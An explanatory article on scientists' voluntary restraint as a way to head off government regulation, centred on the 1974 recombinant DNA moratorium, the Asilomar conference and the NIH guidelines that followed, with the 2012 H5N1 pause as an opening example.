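# Researchers' Self-Restraint as a Way to Forestall Outside Regulation

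## What it means to restrain research in order to forestall regulation

Scientists and technology developers have at times halted or limited their own work before any law required it, partly to keep governments from stepping in. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. They wrote in a joint letter that governments and organisations needed time to find solutions to the problems the work raised. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and one of the letter's initiators, acknowledged that they were also concerned about a government move to stop this kind of research (CIDRAP News, 2012, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

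Comparable episodes include biologists' pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different sources) in the 1970s and the safety commitments that AI companies have made since 2023. Critics have called several of these episodes attempts to forestall regulation. Participants have tended to describe them as precautions, but the same decision can be both.

### Terms

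Self-restraint means limits that researchers or developers place on their own work without being legally required to. It includes a single laboratory's decision to drop an experiment, as well as a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The forestalling motive is the wish to act first so that outsiders do not impose rules. This motive does not imply bad faith, since a researcher can want to keep legislators out and also fear the virus under study.

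Economists have studied this motive mostly in industry. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who said the way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". In their account, firms restrain themselves just enough that the people who would have campaigned for a law no longer think it worthwhile. The political scientist Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), described the same strategy as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are already dealing with the problem. Experiments support the idea that such signals work. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly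 modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Researchers are often protecting their freedom to choose their own questions more than profits, but they too would be relying on a change in what outsiders want.

Self-regulation goes further than self-restraint. It consists of rules, and the people bound by them do most of the writing, interpreting and enforcing. Statutory regulation consists of rules made under a law and enforced by a public body. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the legal scholar Julia Black similarly describes the usual picture of state regulation as legal rules backed by sanctions.

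Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, places self-regulatory arrangements on two scales. The first measures independence from government and runs from rules private to a group, through bodies that include members of the public without giving them the last word, to rules that a minister or public authority must approve. The second measures legal force and runs from purely voluntary standards, through norms whose breach brings ostracism, to binding rules with legal penalties. Conditions attached to research grants are a common intermediate case in science. A funder can withdraw its money from a laboratory that ignores them, but the same experiment may remain legal for anyone who can pay for it privately.

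Both groups of economists and political scientists above use "preempting" regulation to mean forestalling it, but in US law, federal preemption means that federal law overrides state laws. Preemption requires a government to act, whereas forestalling succeeds when no government does. A company might try to forestall regulation by promising voluntary safety tests in the hope that Congress will pass nothing, and might also seek preemption by asking Congress for a mild statute that would cancel stricter state ones.

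### The case for and against leaving it to scientists

Researchers have practical reasons to fear outside rules. Getting a permit takes time, and the group that publishes second may get little credit. Compliance costs money that would otherwise pay for research. Legislators who do not know the field may also write rules that restrict harmless work or are hard to amend once the science has moved on. According to Black, rigidity, poor targeting and officials' lack of knowledge are among the standard complaints about state regulation, though she adds that how far real regulation deserves them is an empirical question. A government that funds research can also stop it without banning it, as the United States did in 2014 when it paused funding for some work on dangerous pathogens.

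Many scientists also value autonomy for its own sake. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that artificial limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter were "unthinkable". In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas quotes Bridgman and disagrees with him. She argues that scientists have the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent unless somebody else takes it over, as the structure of a court allows a defence lawyer to leave the uncovering of crimes to others. But many of the important choices are made during the research itself, such as how to tune a method or interpret ambiguous data, and anyone who took over responsibility for those choices would have to control them. Scientists must therefore either carry the responsibility themselves or give up much of their autonomy to people who will. On this view, scientists need to restrain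 themselves to remain independent, which makes the wish to forestall regulation more respectable than its critics usually allow. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) finds that recent statements of scientists' duties have come to tie research freedom to social responsibility, whereas the dominant view of the late twentieth century set them against each other.

Ogus sets out economic reasons why people outside a field might leave regulation to it. A professional body already has the technical knowledge that a ministry would have to obtain from others. The body and its members are more likely to trust each other, which makes monitoring cheaper, and it can amend an informal rule faster than an agency can amend a formal one. The trade normally pays the running costs, whereas taxpayers would pay those of a public agency. For a fast-moving science, the speed of amendment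 may matter most, because a committee of specialists can change the rules for a dangerous experiment after a single surprising paper.

Self-restraint is also attractive because it can work across borders. A national statute applies only within its own country, and treaties can lack detail. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, points out that the Biological Weapons Convention offers no concrete suggestions for what each country should do at home. A norm among researchers can influence a laboratory in any country, but only if its staff care about their standing with colleagues and journals.

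Another claim is that science already polices itself. According to *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity*, contributors to *Science* and *Nature* argued during the research fraud debates of the early 1980s that replication and peer review would expose false results. One item in *Nature* conceded that this might not hold for all fraud, and certainly not in the short run. This limit matters more when research could cause physical harm, such as through the escape of a virus, because later studies cannot undo that harm the way they can correct a false paper.

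Lawyers complain, in Ogus's survey, that self-regulating bodies are not accountable to the public, that their rules may affect people who had no part in making them, and that one organisation may write the rules, judge the cases and impose the penalties. Economists worry about capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve those it regulates. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay, who says that with self-regulation capture "is there from the outset". Enforcement is also a weak point, since studies of advertising and of commodity exchanges found that the industry's own bodies became aggressive only when they saw a threat of public intervention. If scientific bodies behave the same way, self-regulation works best while legislation remains possible. Ogus doubts that such bodies will always find the threat credible.

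Salloch applies these objections to biology. She argues that reliance on a profession's internal control carries a bias against restricting research, and that professional authority extends only as far as professional training. Training in virology does not equip anyone to judge terrorists' plans or to decide how much risk the public should accept. She concludes that research open to misuse needs both professional self-control and legal oversight.

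Campaigners have gone further and described self-regulation as a tactic. In May 2006 a coalition of 38 organisations addressed *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* to synthetic biologists, who design and build new biological systems and were about to consider a code of self-governance at a conference in Berkeley. In a statement released by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2006), Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said that scientists could not act as "judge and jury" of their own work. The signatories also argued that earlier self-governance by recombinant DNA researchers had delayed proper government regulation, as GMWatch's *Global coalition sounds the alarm on synthetic biology* (2006) records. ETC Group wrote in Salon (2007) that scientists often devise schemes of self-governance to head off public argument and keep officials from looking closely. These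 claims about the effects of self-governance and the intentions behind it need separate evidence, because a code may delay a law that its drafters never thought about.

### Other reasons for restraint

Researchers rarely restrain their work only to forestall regulation. Fear of harm is the easiest of their other motives to explain, because people who work with a pathogen are among the first it would infect, and they may know better than anyone what could go wrong.

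Fear of liability is similar to fear of harm but can lead to different choices. Douglas notes that a judgement of negligence often depends on what a reasonable person in the same community would have done. Researchers who write down their community's standards therefore help determine what will later count as negligence. The written standards give them a defence if they comply but expose them to liability if they don't.

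Outsiders seldom distinguish one laboratory or company from another, so an accident at one can damage the reputation of all. Careful organizations therefore have reason to restrain careless ones even if no legislator is paying attention.

Restraint can also benefit those who practice it. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives the example of fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, whose profits rose and costs fell after they lowered their own catch limits. Scientists racing to publish may likewise welcome a halt that binds everyone, since none of them then loses by waiting. The leader has a more self-serving reason to welcome it, because a halt preserves the lead. Expensive safety standards can have a similar effect by keeping out newcomers who cannot afford them. Economists have long suspected professional rules of creating such barriers to entry.

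Researchers' fear of an accident is hard to separate from their wish to forestall regulation because the same events tend to prompt both. An alarming experiment makes researchers more afraid of an accident and politicians more likely to propose a law, often in the same month.

### Evidence of motive

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the wish to forestall regulation was present, and how much it mattered.

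Letters, minutes and interviews from the time are the most direct evidence of participants' motives, and an unflattering admission is stronger evidence than a public statement of high purpose. Fouchier's acknowledgement in 2012 is such an admission. It establishes that the initiators included people worried about regulation, but not that all 39 signers shared the worry or that they would have carried on with the experiments had no government been watching. Such remarks can't always be taken at face value, because a scientist who is frightened of an experiment may warn reluctant colleagues that the government will act if they do not, simply to persuade them. Silence about regulation proves little either way, since people who hope to reassure legislators have good reason not to mention it. Recollections from decades later are weaker evidence than remarks made at the time, and an opponent's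 accusation shows only what the opponent believed.

The timing of restraint gives some evidence of its motive. If researchers held back before any visible threat of law, forestalling regulation is less likely to have been their main reason, though it remains possible because experienced researchers may see a political reaction coming. Restraint that followed a threat fits the motive, but researchers may equally have been responding to the danger that provoked the threat. Statistics can help when there are many cases. Maxwell and colleagues compared US states and found lower toxic releases where membership of conservation groups, their stand-in for the threat of regulation, was higher. Single episodes in the history of science allow no such comparison, but historians can check whether restraint tightened and loosened as the threat rose and fell while scientific opinion of the danger stayed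 the same.

One piece of evidence about researchers' motives is whether the limits spared the work the field valued most. A moratorium on experiments that nobody was about to perform requires no sacrifice, and it may have been chosen for how it would look. Ogus reports a related suggestion by the economist Barry Weingast that self-regulating bodies tend to favour policies that improve the observable features of an activity. But the most valued work may also have been the safest, in which case sparing it was sensible. Judging motive therefore requires knowing what informed people outside the field thought of the risks at the time. Restraint that did give up valued work is ambiguous too, because researchers may have been worried about a total ban rather than the risks.

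A field's response to a proposed law can suggest why it restrained itself. Researchers who were only worried about harm might be expected to welcome a law that made their own limits binding on everyone. If they instead cite those limits as the reason no law is needed, they are using restraint to forestall regulation, whatever they first intended. Maxwell and colleagues mention a parallel from industry, in which the chemical company Union Carbide used its trade association's voluntary programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Opposition to a bill does not prove the original motive, however, because the bill may be a bad one or the opponents may sincerely think self-control safer. In Germany the Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government, recommended legislation on biological research open to misuse, while the national academy of sciences and the main research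 funder proposed a competing plan based on scientific self-control. Salloch notes that professional bodies in several countries regard self-governance as the most effective way to manage the risk. Support for a law can also mislead, if the law is weak or falls mainly on rivals.

### Credibility, durability and risk reduction

Researchers' motive for restraint matters partly because it may affect three outcomes. One of these, credibility, is the extent to which people outside the field, such as legislators, funders and the public, believe that the restraint is real and accept what researchers tell them about the danger. Credibility depends on what these people believe, so it may not match how trustworthy the researchers are.

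Durability is how long the limits govern what researchers actually do. A written policy can stay in force while its exceptions multiply, so it may stop limiting research before anyone formally withdraws it. Limits can also outlast self-restraint if a legislature or funder makes them compulsory.

Risk reduction means that harm became less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been, so judging it depends on which alternative is used for comparison. A voluntary pause may lower the risk compared with no pause, yet leave it higher than a statute would have, if the pause is the reason the statute never passed. When disasters are rare, years without an accident are weak evidence that the rules are good, because poor rules would often produce the same record.

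## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1975

In July 1974, eleven American biologists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, and researchers complied. Seven months later, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where they ended the pause and recommended safety rules to replace it. The evidence that scientists acted to forestall regulation is much stronger for the conference than for the 1974 request.

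### The feared experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Berg chose the monkey virus SV40. Researchers had isolated SV40 in 1960, found that it caused tumours in hamsters, and then discovered that some batches of polio vaccine contained it.

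Berg's group also planned to join SV40 DNA to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the combination into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium that would copy the tumour-virus DNA as it multiplied. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, microbiologists objected that the laboratory strain, K-12, might pass its new DNA to hardier strains in human intestines, which could then spread tumour-virus genes among people. Most biologists believed that K-12 could no longer live outside a laboratory, but it might still transfer the DNA before it died.

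In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg and objected to putting such genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he then consulted colleagues, most of whom shared Pollack's concern, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Mertz herself decided that she did not want to be responsible for any danger, however small the chance of it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes her recollection and one from Pollack, who said that he was free to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique, and that he would probably have rationalised the danger if it had.

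In 1972 Berg's laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the method as cumbersome and beyond the reach of an average researcher. Within a year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had an easier method. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. This let them insert genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the fear and the excitement to experiments by Mertz and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*.

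### The 1974 letter

Boyer described what the enzyme could do in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience remarked that they could now combine any DNA. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs found about half an hour the next morning, after many participants had left. Those who remained voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee on the problem. Singer and Söll then consulted the full conference by post, and a slim majority wanted the letter published. It appeared in *Science* that September, with a warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

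The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In the letter that followed, Berg's committee and four further signers asked scientists to defer experiments that would:

- create new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
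- join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

In their 1974 letter, Paul Berg and his colleagues asked that plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids be "carefully weighed", but not halted. They also asked the NIH to form an advisory committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

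Berg and Singer later wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that everyone observed the moratorium, despite widespread consternation among scientists about the restrictions and the way the group had announced them. Both were organisers, but other histories agree on this point. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped plasmid experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the signers, set aside his polio studies with the new technique. A company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice forbidding buyers to use them for the deferred experiments.

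Some of this compliance was compulsory. Britain's Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the country's molecular biology, in effect banned the experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people. In France, the officials who reviewed research grants imposed similar limits. American researchers were under no such order, so their restraint is better evidence of what scientists would do voluntarily.

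### Motives in 1974

No bill on recombinant DNA existed when the letter appeared. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the subject about two months after the Asilomar conference, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Berg had dropped his experiment in 1971, when the dispute was still private. After the easier method spread, other scientists kept telephoning him for materials. He recalled that some described a "horror experiment" and, when he questioned them, had not considered the danger at all. These events suggest that the scientists were more worried about accidents than about Congress.

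The committee that wrote the letter did think about tactics, but with other biologists in mind. Baltimore later explained that it took a firm line on the virus and antibiotic experiments because colleagues would accept those limits without much argument. The case against joining animal DNA to plasmids was vaguer, and a strong demand there might have caused the whole appeal to fail. The choice did spare work that leading laboratories were eager to do. Four signers, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, had been putting frog or fruit fly DNA into plasmids. But all four joined after the April meeting, so they were not present when the committee decided which experiments to leave alone.

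Rivalry between specialities played some part. According to a report by the journalist John Lear, which Fredrickson repeats, Cohen learned that the committee had no plasmid expert, feared it would damage his field in particular, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter. The committee had asked people outside its own speciality to make sacrifices, but its limits on animal viruses also directly restricted the work of Berg and several of his colleagues.

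Regulation was also a familiar prospect, even though there was no bill. The US government barred federally funded research on human fetuses in 1974, and an article in *Science* had warned that the public might curtail research if it came to doubt that scientists were responsible. Paul Marks, a medical scientist who handled the Gordon Conference letter for the Academy, wrote in August 1973 that he was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Biologists were therefore thinking about their standing with the public before Berg's committee met.

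Even so, a wish to forestall regulation was at most a secondary reason for the 1974 letter. Its signers asked a federal agency to write guidelines, and some critics expected this to attract regulators. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would alarm the public and lead to restrictions on all research. Another scientist, Irving Crawford, called the letter and the planned meeting an open invitation to "a burgeoning bureaucracy". Twenty years later, Berg and Singer maintained that the main purpose was to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment. They were defending their own conduct, but what they did at the time supports them.

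### Who came to Asilomar

The NIH and the National Science Foundation funded the conference, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chaired the organising committee, whose other active members were Baltimore, Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. Berg took suggestions from colleagues but made the final invitation list himself. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists besides the organisers. Almost all were molecular biologists, including a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

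The remaining attendees were four lawyers. One of them, Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, had heard about the meeting and written to Berg asking to speak.

The organisers made some effort to include critics. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of the activist group Science for the People, but he could not come and proposed a younger colleague from the group. The organisers refused because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King of MIT, another critic, but King said he had received no invitation.

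### Sorting experiments by danger

Three working groups reported on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from animals and other complex organisms. The plasmid group, under Richard Novick, had begun work in November and arrived with a long document that sorted experiments into six classes, from those with hazards known to be insignificant to those too dangerous to perform. The virus group had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its first report, two pages long, the night before the conference opened. Most of its members thought that the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would usually suffice. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, dissented and wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers of DNA.

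The discussion was often bad-tempered. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal bacteria, asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for ending the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's restrictions. Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each kind of experiment and matching the precautions to it. Participants could then disagree about a particular experiment without accepting or rejecting the whole field.

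The final statement had four levels. Peterson sets out the scheme in detail, and the table below gives its main features.

| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray |
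| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or uncharacterised DNA from other warm-blooded animals | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory; weakened bacteria and DNA carriers |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous organisms | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing; treated exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened organisms |

A small group of experiments ranked above these levels and was not to be done even in the best available laboratories. It included work with certain dangerous genes, such as those for toxins, and cultures of ten litres or more that might make harmful products. This category was a compromise between the plasmid group, which had proposed banning some experiments outright, and the other two groups, which had proposed no bans.

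The requirement for weakened organisms came mainly from Brenner, who promoted what the participants called biological containment. Researchers would breed bacteria that could live only in laboratory conditions, along with plasmids and viruses that could not spread to other hosts. An organism that escaped physical containment, such as airlocks and filters, would then die before it could do harm. A group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up on Tuesday night and had designed a safer version by morning.

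Biological containment offered a way to resume experiments that had seemed too risky, so it appealed both to people who feared accidents and to people who wanted to get back to work. Grace notes that the crippled *E. coli* strain researchers later developed was hardier than they had believed. The rules were still a burden, because few high-containment laboratories existed and preparing Berg's own laboratory for recombinant DNA work had already cost tens of thousands of dollars.

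### The lawyers' evening and the vote

For three days the participants talked almost entirely about science. Dworkin writes that the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order until Wednesday night. The one exception he noticed was the often repeated remark that "it was crucial to avoid outside control".

On Wednesday evening Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, spoke about scientists' social responsibility. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania described the forms that regulation could take and told the audience that it was "not competent" to weigh the risks of experiments against their benefits, because that was a decision for society. Dworkin explained that the scientists might be liable for any injuries their work caused, and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. He writes that lawyers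 would have found this elementary, but that it shocked and frightened the scientists. He advised them to "err on the side of overregulating themselves" if they really wished to avoid outside control. Many took this as hostility to their research, though he had meant to help.

The organisers then worked through most of the night on a statement of about 2,500 words. The next day several drafters told Dworkin that the legal discussion had strongly affected both their thinking and the text.

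Participants received the document at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they thought they would lose. But Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. The meeting then went through the statement section by section. Participants proposed amendments too quickly for Dworkin to write them down, and the organisers answered complaints about wording by saying that the statement was not a "legal" document. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, complained that participants were being "railroaded".

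When Berg called for a final vote, Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. One observer counted about four hands against. Lederberg, Watson and Cohen voted no, and Fredrickson names two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, who said they had too. The large majority in favor was less settled than it looked. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, later complained that the published version differed in several significant ways from the draft participants had voted on. The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

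### Motives in 1975

Dworkin is the best single witness that the scientists at Asilomar wanted to forestall outside regulation. He attended the conference, had no research of his own to protect, and admired much of what the scientists had done. He published his account three years later and had some reason to emphasize the effect of his own talk, but Berg's statements support him. Berg has said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". In a 2015 interview with Grace, he also said that the threat of inappropriate regulation was part of why the scientists made recommendations themselves.

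Two recollections of the conference use the word "self-serving", one about doing nothing and the other about self-regulation. In a 2004 essay, which Grace quotes, Berg wrote that Brenner repeatedly warned the participants against doing nothing, predicting that such "apparently self-serving behaviour" would bring public condemnation, and then government interference or even legislation. The phrase comes from Berg's summary, written almost thirty years later, so it may not be what Brenner said. In a recorded interview, DNA Learning Center's *Feelings at Asilomar meeting, Herbert Boyer*, Boyer said that he saw an attempt to regulate science from within to avoid government rules, "in a way that seemed to be self-serving to me". He added that this was only his opinion, and he had found the meeting miserable. But he had signed the 1974 letter, so his remark carries more weight than an outsider's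 suspicion.

Baltimore's opening remarks are harder to use because they survive in two versions. According to Fredrickson, who had access to the tapes, Baltimore told the participants that if they could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. In Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Baltimore warned that the issue would be taken out of their hands, which is a threat rather than an appeal to responsibility. Krimsky uses his version to explain why the organisers later refused to publish the plasmid group's full report. They feared that readers would take it for a minority report, and visible disagreement might have encouraged others to step in.

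Fear of outside regulation gave the participants at Asilomar reasons both to write fewer rules and to write more. Lederberg favored fewer because he worried that the plasmid group's proposals would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Dworkin argued the other way, and his side won, so the wish to forestall regulation probably made the limits stricter. Maxwell and colleagues described a different pattern in industry, where firms do just enough to make a law seem unnecessary. The biologists did not know how much would be enough, and a frightened group may do more than it needs to.

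Roblin observed that after Dworkin's talk some scientists were willing to accept a little regulation, provided that it came from the NIH, which funded their work and let researchers help write its rules. They dreaded inspectors from the Department of Labor. In this case "outside control" meant control by officials who did not know the field and had no obligations to it.

But the lawyers cannot have supplied the whole motive. The plasmid group had started its strict classification three months before they spoke, and Brenner had led a session on biological containment the previous afternoon. Their talks more likely persuaded reluctant scientists to accept limits that the cautious ones already favoured, which may have been what the organisers wanted. In a memoir reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), another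 of the four lawyers recalled being "charged with" making scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Dworkin separates the fear of outside control from the fear of personal liability and calls them "twin terrors". A scientist who feared a lawsuit might have voted for the rules even if no legislature had taken an interest.

### The critics and the organisers' defence

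On the third morning, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People. Its nine signers, including Beckwith and King, were scientists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. Dworkin describes the group's absence as a boycott and thinks it was sensible, since dissenters who came and lost the vote would have lent the result their authority. Beckwith's reply to his invitation suggests that he, at least, stayed away for a simpler reason.

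Krimsky objects to how the organisers ran the meeting. He says they drew participants from fields that stood to gain from the research, with few public health experts and no one representing environmental interests. He also says that the procedure for reaching decisions was unclear and that the organisers controlled dissent. He suggests they could have asked associations of infectious disease specialists for nominations or put out an open call for papers on risk. He concedes that the organisers might have lost control of the issues at a wider meeting, but believes that keeping control was their chief concern.

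The organizers also kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans, and commercial uses received little attention. Berg and Singer say that they left out human genetic engineering deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. Berg and Baltimore also came to think that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, but the restriction favoured the scientists, since it limited the discussion to questions they were trained to judge. One working group did warn about military uses in its report and recommended an international treaty to ban them.

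Dworkin also complained that the meeting never considered whether the research should happen at all. He thought that scientists who set their own rules would always look like foxes guarding a chicken coop, because even if they regulated themselves honestly, they would have no way to prove it.

Dworkin nevertheless defended the organisers. They had halted their own work, told the public about a danger few had heard of, and invited both the press and their opponents. He found it "hard to believe" that any of them were better off than if they had kept quiet. He overstates the sacrifice when he credits them with a two-year moratorium, since only seven months passed between the letter and the vote. But Watson, who resented the whole affair, remembered waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted, because the new rules took time to settle.

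The most useful evidence of the organisers' sincerity is that they knew in 1974 that they were giving up experiments in a fast and competitive field. They do not seem to have foreseen the public reaction, and Zinder later said that none of them had realised what would follow. Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA ran alarming headlines after the conference, and members of Congress began to draft bills. By 1977 Berg was telling a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

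## The NIH guidelines and the defeat of recombinant DNA legislation, 1976–1982

The Asilomar statement had no legal force, and within a year it was losing influence over researchers. On 23 June 1976 the NIH replaced it with guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research over the next two years, but none became law. By 1982 the NIH had exempted most experiments from the guidelines.

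### From a statement to a condition of funding

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first made up mainly of scientists, worked through three drafts before agreeing on a text in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who had become the agency's director that year, then insisted on a public hearing, which annoyed many scientists. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that openness was the only way to reduce the tension and prepare the agency to defend its decisions.

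The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, much like those agreed at Asilomar. Biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, began at EK1, the standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals. In the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the National Institutes of Health acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions.

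Fredrickson stresses that these were guidelines, not regulations, and they mostly used the word "should". But the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, and federal agencies paid for most of the work. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, gives an example of the NIH using that power in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. For academics, the limits were no longer self-restraint, although scientists had written most of them.

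The 1976 guidelines bound only research supported by the NIH, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), so companies spending their own money were free to ignore them. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines. Most companies decided to comply, and firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly later sent projects to the committee for review. But no federal official could use the guidelines to inspect or fine a company that refused, and this gap became the main argument for a law.

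Fredrickson also explains why the agency hurried. Federal law required an environmental impact statement for actions likely to affect the environment, and preparing one could take years. He issued the guidelines before the statement was done because critics in several communities were threatening to have the research regulated or banned locally if no federal standard appeared soon. He adds that guidelines would better protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments. Fredrickson thus admitted that he wanted to forestall local rules, though he also cited the public interest.

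### Cambridge and New York

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised hearing on whether to ban recombinant DNA research. Harvard was planning a moderate-containment laboratory in the city. One protest sign, quoted in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, read "No recombination without representation!" Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

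Harvard and MIT accepted a three-month moratorium on P3 work, which the council later extended by four months, while a board of residents with no background in the field studied the question. The board heard scientists on both sides and recommended precautions close to those of the NIH. In February 1977 the council made these precautions law instead of the ban Vellucci had wanted. Time described the ordinance as only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Genetics and Society*, part of a 1981 report for Congress, concluded that citizens could learn enough about a highly technical subject to set realistic criteria. The ordinance is a counterexample to the claim that outsiders would write crude rules.

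The delay did disrupt research at Harvard. In *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's 1978 article in the Harvard student newspaper, Harvard researchers said that without the moratorium they could have pursued a discovery that Californian scientists went on to make. The biologist Thomas Maniatis left his Harvard laboratory to do the work at Cold Spring Harbor. Yet Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and according to Rice University's account, the city's early rules helped.

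New York's legislature went further and passed a restrictive bill. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as an infringement of academic freedom. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, the journalist Victor McElheny, who had reported on Asilomar, describes the "furious lobbying" that preceded the veto. One of the lobbyists was Norton Zinder, who in 1974 had pressed Berg's group to call for the original pause.

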